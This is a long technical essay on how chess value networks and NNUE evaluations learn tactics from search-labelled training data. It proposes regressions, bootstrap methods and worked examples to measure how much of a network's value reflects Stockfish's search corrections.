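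The fork from the earlier example shows why these methods could put only limited tactical knowledge into a weighted sum. The search correction was 490 centipawns, so RootStrap would raise the weights of all the features present, including the one for a knight on its current square. Every other position with a knight on that square would then score higher too, even without a fork. A weighted sum can learn that some features often accompany tactics, but it cannot calculate whether a particular combination works, so r stays low.

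Veness and colleagues tested the methods in a program called Meep, which had 1,812 features covering material, piece placement, pawn structure, mobility and king safety. The weights started at small random values, and the program learned from games against itself. On a scale where the untrained version had a rating of 250, the best ratings were:

| Training method | Elo |
|---|---:|
| TD-Leaf | 1068 |
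| RootStrap with alpha-beta | 1362 |
| TreeStrap with minimax | 1807 |
| TreeStrap with alpha-beta | 2157 |

All versions of Meep searched while playing, so the ratings measure how useful each evaluation was to a search rather than how many tactics it contained. TreeStrap also had the advantage of learning from many positions per search, including odd ones that seldom occur in games, and this has little to do with tactics at the root.

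TD-Leaf's weak result shows why p matters. Its target depends on a position that the players reached, so a blunder can corrupt the label. KnightCap's developers had to discard examples in which the opponent blundered or played an unpredictable move. RootStrap and TreeStrap take their targets from the search of the current position, so a tactic that the search can reach counts in full even if a player then misses it. Meep's training searches also ended with a quiescence search of all captures and replies to check, so exchanges were settled even in the shallowest targets.

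### Copying Stockfish into a large network

Ruoss and colleagues applied the same principle to large neural networks, with Stockfish 16 as a fixed teacher. They took 10 million games that people played on Lichess in February 2023 and removed duplicate positions. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds scoring each position and another 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move. This produced about 530 million position scores and 15.3 billion move scores.

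The researchers converted the scores to win percentages and divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the correct bin. The largest had 270 million parameters. The labels reflect any tactic Stockfish found in 50 milliseconds, whether or not the human players found it, so p is effectively 1 for those tactics.

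The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of the puzzles, which memory of particular positions cannot explain, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training set. Larger networks solved more puzzles, but with diminishing returns. The version with 9 million parameters solved 88.9% and the one with 136 million solved 94.5%.

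The largest network was still weaker than Stockfish at the setting that produced its training labels. It solved fewer puzzles and rated 2299 in a tournament between engines, against Stockfish's 2711. The puzzle figures may exaggerate the gap slightly, because the test requires the exact sequence of moves in the solution. The training labels give every forced mate a score of 100%, so they don't train the network to prefer a mate in three to a mate in five.

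Strong players who reviewed the network's games found that a single tactical blunder decided most of the games it lost to other engines. In one game, it took a pawn with 21...Bxh3 and White replied 22.g4. This quiet pawn move opened a line from White's queen to the bishop and blocked the bishop's retreat. A quiescence search limited to captures would also miss 22.g4, but an ordinary search finds it two plies into the line.

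Two other tests suggest what limits r. In the first, the researchers varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. On a smaller set of 1,000 puzzles, the 2-layer network solved 54.7%, the 4-layer network solved 40.5%, and the networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved about 80%. Very shallow networks therefore seem to contain far fewer tactics, although the 4-layer network solved fewer puzzles than the 2-layer one.

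In the second test, the 9-million-parameter network played Fischer random chess, in which the back-rank pieces start on shuffled squares. Its rating against other programs fell from 2054 to 1539. The rules of capture and check are the same, so much of what the network had learned apparently depended on familiar kinds of position. Openings and strategy also change in this version, so the drop does not measure tactics alone.

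### Whether longer searches give better labels

If a network learns tactics from search scores, a longer search might be expected to teach it more. Ruoss and colleagues tested this with a network of 9 million parameters and labels for 1 million games. They varied the time that Stockfish spent on each label:

| Time per label | Puzzles solved | Best move predicted |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.05 seconds | 84.0% | 62.2% |
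| 0.1 seconds | 85.4% | 62.5% |
| 0.2 seconds | 84.3% | 62.6% |
| 0.5 seconds | 83.3% | 63.0% |

The puzzle column shows no clear benefit from ten times as much search. All four networks were tested on the same 1,000 puzzles, which gives each score a margin of error of about ±2.3 percentage points. Scores also vary between training runs. The standard network scored 83.3% in one of the other comparisons and 82.0% in another, apparently with the same settings. The test could have detected a large effect, but not a gain of one or two points.

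The last column is harder to interpret because the researchers labelled each network's test set with the same time limit as its training data. The network trained on 0.05-second labels had to predict Stockfish's choice after 0.05 seconds, and the network trained on 0.5-second labels had to predict its choice after 0.5 seconds. The rise from 62.2% to 63.0% could mean that the network learned more from longer searches, or that Stockfish's choices are more consistent after a longer search and so are easier to predict.

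The experiment suggests that 50-millisecond searches were enough for a small network to learn most of the puzzle skill it could get from this kind of data. Stockfish can examine many positions in that time, so the labels already reflect the easier tactics. Longer searches would mainly add harder tactics, which a small network may be unable to learn. The experiment does not rule out that longer searches would help a network with 270 million parameters, and it did not test labels from much weaker searches or from static scores alone.

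The choice of training positions mattered far more. Ruoss and colleagues normally used each distinct position equally often, and the small network solved 83.3% of the puzzles. When they instead sampled positions as often as they occur in real games, it solved 49.9%. Common opening positions then took up more of the training, so the network learned from less varied positions.

### The extra move in a "searchless" player

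Puzzle scores are weaker evidence of what a single forward pass can do than they seem, because choosing a move with a value network takes a one-ply search. The program makes the first move of every tactic before the network evaluates the resulting position.

In the fork example, the program would run the network on the position after the knight's jump, where the knight already attacks both rooks. Recognising that this position is good for White is much easier than spotting the fork one move earlier. The network could solve the puzzle even if its value for the original position were no higher than the static score.

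The residual concerns the value of the original position, so an analyst should use the output of one forward pass on that position. An analyst can also compare this output with the best value after any legal move. If the output is 0.5 and the best value after a move is 0.9, the one-ply search has found something that the original value does not reflect.

The main networks of Ruoss and colleagues need particular care because they predict action values. They take a position and a move as input and predict the expected result of playing that move, so they give no single value for the position. An analyst could use the highest value among the legal moves, of which there are about 30 on average, but that score would come from comparing all possible first moves.

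Ruoss and colleagues also trained a state-value network, which suits this comparison better because it gives one value to each position. The action-value version played better when both learned from the same number of games, but those games gave it about 30 times as many training examples. With 40 million examples each, the two had almost equal ratings. The state-value version was 264 Elo above a network that copied Stockfish's best moves, and the action-value version was 252 Elo above it. An analyst who uses the state-value version would therefore lose little in quality.

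More recent results show how much the extra move contributes. Monroe and colleagues tested two Leela networks in two ways: by choosing the move with the highest policy probability after one forward pass, and by comparing the values after all legal moves. Leela-CF uses the newer Chessformer design, a transformer that treats the 64 squares as separate inputs, while Leela-CNN is an older convolutional network of similar size. They also retested the networks of Ruoss and colleagues, the largest of which solved 94.2% of the puzzles in the retest.

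| Network | How it chooses a move | Puzzles solved | Elo |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Leela-CF | Policy, one pass | 93.5% | 2374 |
| Leela-CF | Values of all legal moves | 97.2% | 2466 |
| Leela-CNN | Policy, one pass | 82.1% | 2096 |
| Leela-CNN | Values of all legal moves | 92.5% | 2168 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | Values of all legal moves | 94.2% | 2299 |

Comparing all legal moves with the value head reduced Leela-CF's failures from 6.5% to 2.8% and Leela-CNN's from 17.9% to 7.5%. The extra ply may explain the improvement, but so may the different training targets of the policy and value heads. Still, Leela-CF's 97.2% success rate comes from the value head plus one ply of search, and the value from a single pass probably contains less tactical information.

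Leela-CF also shows that a network can learn at least as much about tactics from game results as from search scores. It solved more puzzles than the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues while using about a third of the computation per move. This removes one reason to avoid Leela for this purpose, the worry that a network would learn too little about individual tactics from a signal as noisy as a win, draw or loss. The comparison doesn't show that game results are the better target, because the two projects also used different designs and training positions.

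Leela-CF takes the current position and the seven before it as input. When some of the earlier positions are missing, the standard procedure repeats the earliest one available. An analyst can therefore run the network on a position without the moves that led there, but should handle game history the same way for every position. Otherwise, part of the residual could come from differences in history, which none of the engine scores on the ladder take into account in the same way.

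### NNUE and the removal of tactical positions

The search calls an NNUE network very many times, so the network has to be small and fast. It also has less need to evaluate unfinished exchanges, because the quiescence search resolves them.

Its training target is usually a mixture of a search score and the game result, both expressed as expected results:

target = λ × search score + (1 − λ) × game result.

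A post in the forum thread *NNUE — Newbie Questions* explains that the training target uses only search scores when λ = 1 and only game results when λ = 0. The engine Arasan had recently used 0.75. The description of *sable chess net*, a network for a small engine, gives λ as 0.9.

Since the first version, Stockfish's developers have relied increasingly on Leela for the scores. According to Stockfish's release notes, version 14 learned from billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish. The notes for Stockfish 18 mention more than 100 billion positions of Leela data. For version 19, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong Leela network.

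Current NNUE is trained on Leela's scores, which is another reason to keep it out of the ladder's leaves. Any tactical or positional knowledge in those scores could pass to NNUE during training. If a search with current NNUE agreed closely with Leela's value head, part of the agreement would come from that training.

A tactical label has no effect if developers remove its position from the training data. In the 2020 thread *Pytorch NNUE training*, Gary Linscott describes skipping positions in which the recorded best move is a capture, and reports that this seemed to work quite well. The developer of *sable chess net* also removes positions in which the side to move is in check, arguing that they would only teach the network to imitate search, which it has no mechanism to do. That claim is too strong in general, because Ruoss and colleagues show that large networks can learn much of what a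 search finds. It is more plausible for a network small enough to run inside a search.

Another approach replaces a tactical position with the quiet one that follows it. John Stanback describes doing this for his engine Wasp in a 2023 forum thread, *Games for Training NNUE?*. He searches each position to depth 4, saves the quiet position at the end of the best line, and scores it with a new search of 35,000 nodes. Like TD-Leaf, this trains the evaluation on positions at the ends of lines.

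Tan and Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, define a quiet position with explicit thresholds. They keep a position only if the side to move is not in check, the static score is within 60 centipawns of the quiescence score, and the static score is within 70 centipawns of an ordinary search score. In the notation used here, with q for the quiescence score, the last two conditions are

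|H₀ − q| ≤ 60 and |H₀ − H_d| ≤ 70.

This filter removes every position with a large search correction, which is exactly the quantity that the comparison is meant to study.

The filters treat the queen exchange and the fork from the earlier examples differently. Linscott's rule removes the queen exchange, because the best move is a capture, but keeps the fork, because the best move is a quiet knight jump. The network can then learn that a position like the fork has a high score. Stanback's method replaces the queen exchange with the position after the recapture, and the fork with a position in which White has already won the rook. Material alone largely explains the scores of both replacements. The thresholds of Tan and Medina remove both original positions because their corrections, 920 and 490 centipawns, are too large.

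The evidence that filtering improves playing strength is mostly informal. In the 2021 forum thread *Tactics in training data*, the programmer Jonathan Kreuzer reported a clear but modest gain from using quiet positions. Connor McMonigle, who wrote the engine Seer, found in limited tests that removing positions where a player made a tactical move worked better than following captures to a quiet position. Niels Abildskov started the thread because networks he had trained on search scores gave away queens, while networks trained on static scores played better. He later fixed a sign error in his scores, but the problem remained, so its cause is unclear.

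Tan and Medina tested their filter on Chinese chess, where the engine with the new network won 65% of its games against the version with a handcrafted evaluation. They also say that tactical positions made training slower and less accurate. But they do not report a match against a network trained without the filter, so the 65% reflects the whole method rather than filtering alone.

Andrew Grant reported in the 2023 thread that his strongest networks learned from games with 40,000 nodes per move, and that 80,000 nodes made them weaker. He suggested that the data from the longer searches was "too accurate" for training. Like the label-time results of Ruoss and colleagues, this is consistent with small networks being unable to use the additional tactics, although Grant gave no detailed figures.

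### What each network should show

These differences lead to separate predictions for how much of the search correction each network's value should reflect. The predictions are based on the training methods, not on measurements.

| Network | Exchanges | Short tactics that begin with a quiet move | Long combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero or Leela value head | Most | Much | Less as length increases |
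| Large state-value network trained on Stockfish scores | Most | Much | Less, and only what the labelling search found |
| NNUE trained without positions where the best move is a capture | Little | Some | Little |
| NNUE trained without positions that have large search corrections | Little | Little | Little |

A network trained on quiet positions can still contain some tactics. It can respond to an attacked queen, for example, because it has learned from quiet positions in which the attack was harmless or the defence adequate. Recent versions of Stockfish also include threats in NNUE's input, which should make some tactics easier to recognise. Filtering tactical positions out of the training data leaves the network's output on them largely unconstrained, so its values there could be erratic as well as too close to the static score.

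Leela's value head remains the best main subject because it should contain many tactics. A state-value network trained on Stockfish scores would be a useful positive control. Its labels certainly contain search corrections, so if the ladder detected none in the network, the method would probably be at fault.

An NNUE network trained only on positions with small search corrections would be useful because its value should reflect few tactics but could still contain positional knowledge that a handcrafted evaluation picks up only through search. If search-backed scores explained its residual as well as they explained Leela's, the improvement in Leela's case would probably come more from positional knowledge than from tactics. The analyst would need to train this network specially or know exactly how its developers filtered the data, because a rule that removes only captures leaves many forks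 and quiet sacrifices in the training set.

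## Fitting the regressions and measuring residual shrinkage

Once an analyst has the network's value and engine scores at increasing depths for each position, the analyst puts them all on one scale, fits three small regressions at each depth, and tests them on games not used in the fitting. The two results that matter at each depth are how strongly the network's value responds to the search correction and how much the static residual shrinks when the regression includes that correction.

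### One scale for every score

A value network predicts the result of a game, so the natural common scale is the expected score, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. For Leela this is the win probability plus half the draw probability, and for AlphaZero it is (v + 1)/2. The Lichess formula given earlier, divided by 100, puts engine scores on the same scale:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)).

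All scores should be from the point of view of the side to move.

Write E₀ for the converted static score and E_d for the converted score of a search to depth d. The search correction on the common scale is then

C_d = E_d − E₀.

In the queen exchange from the earlier examples, the correction of 920 centipawns becomes 0.48 after conversion. In the fork, 490 centipawns become 0.35. A search that raises a score from +900 to +1,400 makes a correction of 500 centipawns, slightly more than in the fork, but this becomes only 0.03 because the side to move was already winning. Without the conversion, positions like this would dominate the regression.

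No formula is right for every purpose. Lichess bases its curve on games between players rated about 2300 and says it may change the formula. According to lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, the slope of such a curve depends on the players' ratings, and engines don't have to follow one, since any rescaling that keeps the moves in the same order leaves their play unchanged. *KnightCap* (Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, 1999) used a steeper curve, on which an extra pawn was worth an expected score of 0.625, compared with 0.59 on the Lichess curve. In current Stockfish, a one-pawn advantage means a 50% chance of winning, which gives an expected score of about 0.75 if nearly all the other games are draws.

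A value head that learned from strong players will therefore probably react more to an extra pawn than the Lichess formula does. The regression can correct most of this because it fits its own slope. The comparison requires every rung to use the same formula, because if the analyst tuned it separately at each depth, a better fit could come from either the search or the tuning. To check that the shape of the curve is not driving the result, the analyst can repeat the analysis with the constant doubled, or add (E₀ − 0.5)³ as a predictor in every regression that includes the static score.

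A new engine version can also change the scale. *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (Nurnberg, 2026) describes an update after which Stockfish displays roughly +100 for a position it previously displayed as +78. The update changed only the displayed numbers, but the expected score on the Lichess curve would rise from 0.57 to 0.59.

Forced mates need a fixed rule, and the simplest is to count a mate for the side to move as 1 and a mate against it as 0, whatever the length. The exact rule makes little difference, because a score of +1,500 is already 0.996 on this scale. Leaving out positions with a mate score would be worse, because deeper searches find more mates. Each deeper rung would lose more positions, and the lost positions would be among the most tactical in the sample.

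The two programs can still differ near the ends of the scale. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) reports that Leela gives a value of −1 or 1 only when it finds a certain loss or win, and that this difference in scoring policy artificially inflated Stockfish's changes in evaluation relative to Leela's. In the regressions, this difference could make the network seem to respond slightly less to a decisive tactic than it does.

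### The same positions, split by game

The analysis should include only positions that have a score from every evaluation being compared. R² depends on both the size of the errors and how much the network's values vary within the sample. An error variance of 0.02 gives an R² of 0.8 if the values have a variance of 0.10, but only 0.6 if they have a variance of 0.05. If the depth-12 sample lacked some of the positions in the depth-4 sample, R² could change even if the deeper search explained the network's values no better.

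The analyst should assign whole games to either the training set or the test set, because neighbouring positions in a game are nearly the same. McGrath and colleagues limited AlphaZero's training to an average of at most 30 positions per game for the same reason. Ruoss and colleagues took their test games from a different month than their training games. Even so, 14.7% of the test positions also occurred in the training set, mostly because players repeat popular openings. Ruoss and colleagues kept these positions to avoid changing the mix of test positions. For a regression, removing duplicates before the split is easier.

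Overfitting is a minor problem with two or three coefficients and tens of thousands of positions, but it becomes more serious when a regression has dozens of free weights. Splitting by game is useful in both cases because the game is also the right unit for measuring uncertainty.

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the data and repeating the calculation on each one. Here it should draw games instead of positions:

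```
fit every regression on the training games
repeat 2,000 times:
    draw games from the test set at random, with replacement,
        until the sample has as many games as the test set
    for each depth:
        compute R² for each regression on this sample
        compute the share of the static residual removed
report the range that holds the middle 95% of each result
```

Drawing single positions would make the intervals much too narrow. Suppose the test set has 1,000 games with 30 positions each, and the errors of two positions from the same game have a correlation of 0.3. The 30,000 positions carry about as much information as 30,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.3), or roughly 3,100, independent ones. The correct interval is therefore about three times as wide as the one from drawing single positions.

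The analyst should use the same bootstrap samples for every depth. A sample with many difficult games raises the errors at every depth, and this increase largely cancels when the analyst subtracts the error at one depth from the error at another. The difference between two depths can therefore be quite precise even if the result at each depth has a wide interval. To get an interval for a coefficient, the analyst resamples the training games and refits the regression on each sample.

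### Three fits

For each depth, the analyst fits three regressions by least squares:

static: v = c + b·E₀

search: v = c + b·E_d

combined: v = c + b·E₀ + a·C_d

Each regression has its own values of b and c. The search regression replaces the static score with the search-backed one. The combined regression keeps the static score and adds the search correction with a separate slope, a.

Since E_d = E₀ + C_d, the combined regression reduces to the static regression when a = 0 and to the search regression when a = b. The static regression therefore assumes that C_d, the change search makes to the static evaluation, has no weight in the network's output, while the search regression assumes that it has the same weight as E₀. The combined regression estimates the weight of C_d from the data.

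If b is 1, the slope a measures how much of the search's correction is already reflected in the network's value. A slope of 0 means none of it is, and a slope of 1 means all of it is, so a combination worth 0.3 raises the value by 0.3 on average. This slope is the quantity a = p × r in the earlier model.

If b is not 1, the ratio a/b is the better measure. Suppose a network's output is highly sensitive to every advantage, with b = 1.2 and a = 0.6. An advantage revealed by search then changes the output half as much as an equal advantage already visible in the static score. The ratio can exceed 1 at low depths. For example, a short search may find only the win of a pawn in a line that eventually wins a rook, while the network's output reflects the whole line. A clearly negative slope is a reason to check for sign errors.

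The second measure is the share of the static residual that the search correction removes:

share removed = 1 − (squared error of combined fit) / (squared error of static fit)

This is the same as

share removed = (R²_combined − R²_static) / (1 − R²_static).

A share of 0 means the correction doesn't help predict the value, and a share of 1 means the combined fit is perfect. On test games, the share can be slightly negative if the correction is useless.

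### A worked example

Suppose the network's value is

v = E₀ + a·C + u,

where u is everything the network knows, or wrongly believes, that neither the static score nor the search correction captures. Let the three parts be independent, with variances of 1 for E₀, 0.5 for C and 0.3 for u. The units are arbitrary, since only the proportions matter. Let a be 0.6.

The variance of v is 1 + 0.6² × 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.48. The static score accounts for 1 of this, so its R² is 1/1.48, or 0.68. The combined regression also captures the tactical part, 0.18, so its R² is 1.18/1.48, or 0.80.

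The search score is E₀ + C, with a variance of 1.5. Its covariance with v is 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3, so its R² on its own is 1.3² / (1.5 × 1.48), or 0.76.

The static residual has a variance of 0.18 + 0.3 = 0.48. The correction removes 0.18 of it, or 37.5%.

An analyst who compared only the static and search scores would see R² rise from 0.68 to 0.76 and the residual shrink by 26%, well short of 37.5%. The search regression gives the correction the same weight as the static score, although this network gives it only 60% as much. The regression therefore gains from including the tactics but adds error by overweighting them.

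With smaller values of a, the simple comparison can point in the wrong direction:

| a | R², static | R², search | R², combined | Share removed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 13% |
| 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 62.5% |

If the network's value reflects no tactics, the search score does much worse than the static score because the correction is pure noise. It still does worse at a = 0.3, where tactics account for 13% of the static residual. The two scores tie when a is about 0.45, where tactics account for a quarter of the residual, and the search score does better only above that point.

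The weight on the correction at which the two scores tie depends on the correction's variance. They tie at just under 0.5 if that variance is small compared with the static score's, and at 0.37 if it is twice as large. Comparing single R² values therefore mainly shows whether the network gives the correction more or less than about half weight, not how much of the residual is tactical.

The share removed also depends on the sample. In the example, the share is 0.36 × 0.5 / (0.36 × 0.5 + 0.3). For the same network, it would be 71% in a collection of puzzles where the correction has a variance of 2, and 11% in a set of quiet positions where the variance is 0.1. The slope would be 0.6 in all three cases if the network responded equally well to every kind of tactic. Both measures are therefore worth reporting, along with the variance of the correction.

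Two kinds of error make both measures too low. The first is error in the search. Suppose the engine's correction equals the true one plus independent noise with a variance of 0.25. The estimated slope in the example then falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the share removed falls from 37.5% to 25%, even though the network is the same. A low slope can therefore mean that the search is unreliable.

The second is error in the network's tactical judgement. The weaker network from the earlier model sorted four out of five positions correctly. All the variation in its value within that set came from whether it detected a combination, but the true correction explains only 36% of that variation. The other 64% comes from missed combinations and false alarms, and it stays in the residual. So the variation that remains after the search correction isn't necessarily positional.

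### Regression on the terms at the end of the line

The three regressions use Stockfish's total score, with its fixed weights. To let the regression choose the weights instead, the analyst enters the terms separately:

v = f(c + w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)).

Here, s is the position, φ₁ to φₖ are its handcrafted terms, and f is an S-shaped curve that keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. McGrath and colleagues used a similar curve for AlphaZero.

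Comparing this regression with one on the search score would be unfair, because this one has k free weights and the search-score regression has only one. Adding the search score to the separate terms would be fairer, but the search score would still be computed with Stockfish's own weights.

Minimax offers a way round this because the score that a search returns is the static score of one position, the one at the end of the main line, where both sides have played their best moves. Veness and colleagues call this position the "principal leaf". Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, in *TDLeaf(λ)*, illustrate the idea with a three-ply tree whose eight final positions have scores from −9 to 5. The search returns 4, the score of the final position that best play reaches.

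The analyst can therefore evaluate this final position, split its score into the usual terms, and fit new weights to them. If ℓ_d is the position at the end of the depth-d main line, the regression is

v = f(c + w₁φ₁(ℓ_d) + … + wₖφₖ(ℓ_d)).

Both regressions now have the same terms and the same number of parameters. They differ only in the position that supplies the terms.

In the fork example, material is level before the line is played, and the other terms add up to +10. At the end of the line, White is a rook ahead, which is worth 500, and the other terms add up to 0. If the network values a rook at 550, a regression on Stockfish's total would leave the extra 50 in the residual. A regression on separate terms can account for it by raising the weight of material.

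The other side may be to move at the end of the line, so the analyst has to take all the terms from the point of view of the side that was to move at the start of the line. Exchanges can also turn a middlegame into an endgame, so the terms should already include Stockfish's adjustment for the phase of the game. Stockfish 8 is convenient because its terms allow comparison with earlier work. Sandmann and colleagues used it for the same reason.

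Stockfish chose the main line with its original weights, and new weights might lead it to choose another. Veness and colleagues note that a small change in the evaluation can switch the main line to a completely different part of the tree. The fitted weights therefore describe how the network values the positions that Stockfish's lines lead to, but they would not necessarily make a good evaluation for a search. Searching again with them would produce a different ladder.

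The weights from the two regressions are also hard to compare because positions at the end of a search differ from positions in games. For example, quiescence search has already resolved most captures in the end-of-search positions, so the threats term probably varies less there and its weight will be less certain. Baxter and colleagues believe the difference between the two kinds of positions is why their program learned better from those at the end of a search.

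The regression on end-of-line terms has the same weakness as the search regression in the worked example. It drops the terms of the starting position, so it can do worse than the static version even if the network reflects some tactics. One more parameter solves this:

v = f(c + Σᵢ wᵢ [φᵢ(s) + a(φᵢ(ℓ_d) − φᵢ(s))]).

This is the regression on the starting position when a = 0 and on the end of the line when a = 1. The analyst can try values of a in steps of 0.05, fit the weights each time, and keep the value with the lowest error on the training games. The two positions share one set of weights, so search-backed terms can't improve the fit just by doubling the number of free weights. At 0 and 1, a means the same thing as the earlier slope, but the values in between are not exactly comparable because the correction now comes before the conversion to expected scores.

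The experience of Baxter and colleagues suggests that it would be difficult to predict the network equally well without search, even with a richer set of static terms. Their program, KnightCap, grew to 5,872 features. It easily beat Crafty when Crafty could search no deeper than KnightCap, but it regularly lost to faster programs that searched further. They concluded that fixing this through the evaluation alone would require predicting tactics statically, "something that seems very difficult to do".

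### Recovering the end of the line

Stockfish prints its main line, marked "pv", with each search result. The analyst can add those moves to the starting position and ask for the static evaluation:

```
ucinewgame
position fen [the starting position]
go depth 8
position fen [the starting position] moves [the main line]
eval
```

The final static score should match the search score, after any change of sign. If it doesn't, the printed line does not lead to the position that produced the score.

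The hash table is the usual cause of short main lines. When a search reaches a position it has already scored, it can reuse the stored score and stop there. The score is valid, but the moves that produced it are missing. Hyatt, a computer scientist, notes that programmers have discussed these short lines for more than 50 years. In the forum thread *PV can be shorter than max depth searched*, a user describes an engine that announces mate in 10 but shows only the first five moves. Clearing the table before each search removes old entries, but the search refills it as it runs, so main lines can still be cut short.

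Linscott (2014), in *Dev Builds » 20141112-2116*, describes a change that stopped Stockfish from using stored scores to cut short its main line. After the change, the score at the end of the line matched the search score about 99% of the time. Most of the exceptions came from quiescence search, which sometimes still used a stored score. Developers have changed the search many times since, so an analyst should measure the match rate for the release in use.

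Linscott also mentions the drawback that the engine prints a line of only two moves when the true score falls outside the range the search is testing. Stockfish marks such a score as an upper or lower bound. The analyst should wait for the exact score that follows.

Some positions have no usable terms even if the line is complete. A line that ends in checkmate has no static score, and one that ends in a draw by repetition has a search score of zero, whatever the terms add up to. Two lines can also tie for best and end in different positions. Baxter and colleagues considered such ties extremely rare and chose between them at random.

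The most reliable solution is to write a simple search that stores the final position with its score. Veness and colleagues used a similarly simple search in training, with no knowledge-based pruning in its quiescence search. Such a search is much slower than Stockfish, but a few plies are enough for most tactics that a value network is likely to reflect.

The excluded positions are not a random sample, because mates and repetitions often follow from forcing play and leaving them out removes tactical positions. The analyst should compare the two regressions only on positions with a usable final position at every depth, and report how many positions this excludes. The three simpler regressions use only the scores, so the analyst can also run them on the excluded positions to see whether those behave differently.

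### Plotting shrinkage against depth

The main graph plots the share of the static residual removed against search level, from quiescence to depth 20, with a bootstrap interval at each point. A second graph should show the slope.

A single slope for the whole correction can produce a misleading curve. Suppose quiescence search, the next few plies and the deeper plies each add an independent part to the correction, and the network reflects these parts to different degrees:

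| Part of the correction | Variance | Slope |
|---|---:|---:|
| Found by quiescence search | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Added by depth 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Added by depth 12 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

As before, let u have a variance of 0.3. With a single slope, the share removed rises from 30% at the quiescence rung to 42% at depth 4, then falls to 36% at depth 12. It falls because the depth-12 search adds long tactics that have little effect on the network's output, and a single slope gives them the same weight as the short ones. The depth-12 search is no less accurate in this example.

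The remedy is to enter the steps E_q − E₀, E₄ − E_q and E₁₂ − E₄ in order as separate predictors, each with its own slope, where E_q is the converted quiescence score. The share removed is then 30%, 44% and 44%, and the slopes show how the network's response declines with depth. In real data the steps will be correlated, partly because of the zigzag between odd and even depths, so the slopes will be less certain than in this example.

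The curve levels off when a deeper search no longer helps to predict the network's value. This can happen because the search has stopped changing its scores, so the next step has almost no variance. It can also happen because the scores are still changing in ways that the network's value does not follow, so the step has plenty of variance but a slope near 0. The second cause is the main one in the example. Plotting each step's variance beside its slope distinguishes the two causes.

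A section of the curve can also look flat because there is too little data. If the share rises by 0.2 percentage points between depths 12 and 20, with an interval from −3 to +3.4, the curve could still be rising. The relevant interval is the bootstrap interval for the difference between the two depths, rather than the intervals around the separate points.

The height of the plateau is the share of the static residual that this engine's search corrections can predict in these positions. If the plateau is at 44%, the remaining 56% can include positional knowledge, the network's tactical mistakes and tactics that the search missed.

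The last step is to group the positions by the size of the search correction. The limits Tan and Medina used to filter training data can serve only as a starting point, because they come from tests of a Chinese chess engine. Their limit for an ordinary search, 70 centipawns, is a correction of about 0.06 in a level position. Reasonable groups might be corrections below 0.06, from 0.06 to 0.2, and above 0.2. In a level position, a correction of 0.2 is a little over two pawns.

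The analyst should sort positions by the correction at one fixed depth, such as 20, so that the groups stay the same at every depth. The analyst should fit the regression to all the training positions together and divide positions into groups only when testing. R² within a group is hard to interpret because a group of small corrections has little variation for the search to explain. Each group's contribution to the total fall in squared error is a clearer measure.

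Suppose 85% of the positions have small search corrections, and adding the correction lowers their average squared error from 0.0100 to 0.0095. In the other 15%, the error falls from 0.040 to 0.020. The overall error then falls by 24%, from 0.0145 to about 0.0111. The positions with large corrections account for 88% of that fall, as expected if the residual is largely tactical. If most of the fall came instead from positions where search barely changes the score, the residual would more likely have shrunk for a reason other than tactics.

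## What regressions on AlphaZero have shown

The closest published work to this analysis is McGrath and colleagues' study of AlphaZero (preprint 2021, journal article 2022). They predicted Stockfish's static score from the network's activations, and the network's value from static terms. They did not use search-backed scores, so their results can't show how much of the gap is tactical. But most of their largest errors in predicting Stockfish's score came from positions where one side could capture a queen, which is where a static score is least reliable.

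### Reading Stockfish's score from the activations

McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games, and removed duplicate positions. For Stockfish's scores, they fitted each regression on 100,000 positions, used 30,000 more to choose its settings and tested it on another 30,000. They split the data by position rather than by game, but this probably did little harm because 160,000 positions from 100,000 games average fewer than two per game.

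The network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 16,384 activations. The researchers fitted "probes" to each block. A probe is a small regression that predicts a property of the position from the activations. With activations zᵢ and weights wᵢ, the prediction is

ĉ = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

The fit minimises the average squared error plus a penalty proportional to |w₁| + |w₂| + …, which pushes most weights to zero. Such a restricted probe can find information that the network has already computed, but it can compute little itself. The properties included Stockfish 8's total score, its separate terms and 116 that the researchers programmed themselves, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces. For comparison, they fitted probes to the raw input and to an untrained network.

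Stockfish's total score was hard to predict early in AlphaZero's training. Accuracy began to rise after about 16,000 of the million training steps, and from 64,000 steps onward R² after ten of the network's blocks was above 0.75. This is a substantial overlap, since AlphaZero was never trained on Stockfish scores.

The missing quarter is only the part of Stockfish's score that a sparse linear probe could not read from the network, so it does not measure the gap itself. If a network represented Stockfish's score perfectly in one block but based its value mostly on other things, the probe would have an R² of 1 and the gap would still be large.

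### Threats in early and late blocks

In well-trained networks, the probe's accuracy for Stockfish's threats and imbalance terms peaked in an early block and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either discards this information after using it or stores it in a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

Later work makes the second possibility more plausible. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, reports that the information a neural-network probe can read may increase during training while the linearly readable part decreases. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports a similar late-layer drop in a transformer, with up to 85% accuracy for human concepts in early layers and weaker agreement in deeper ones.

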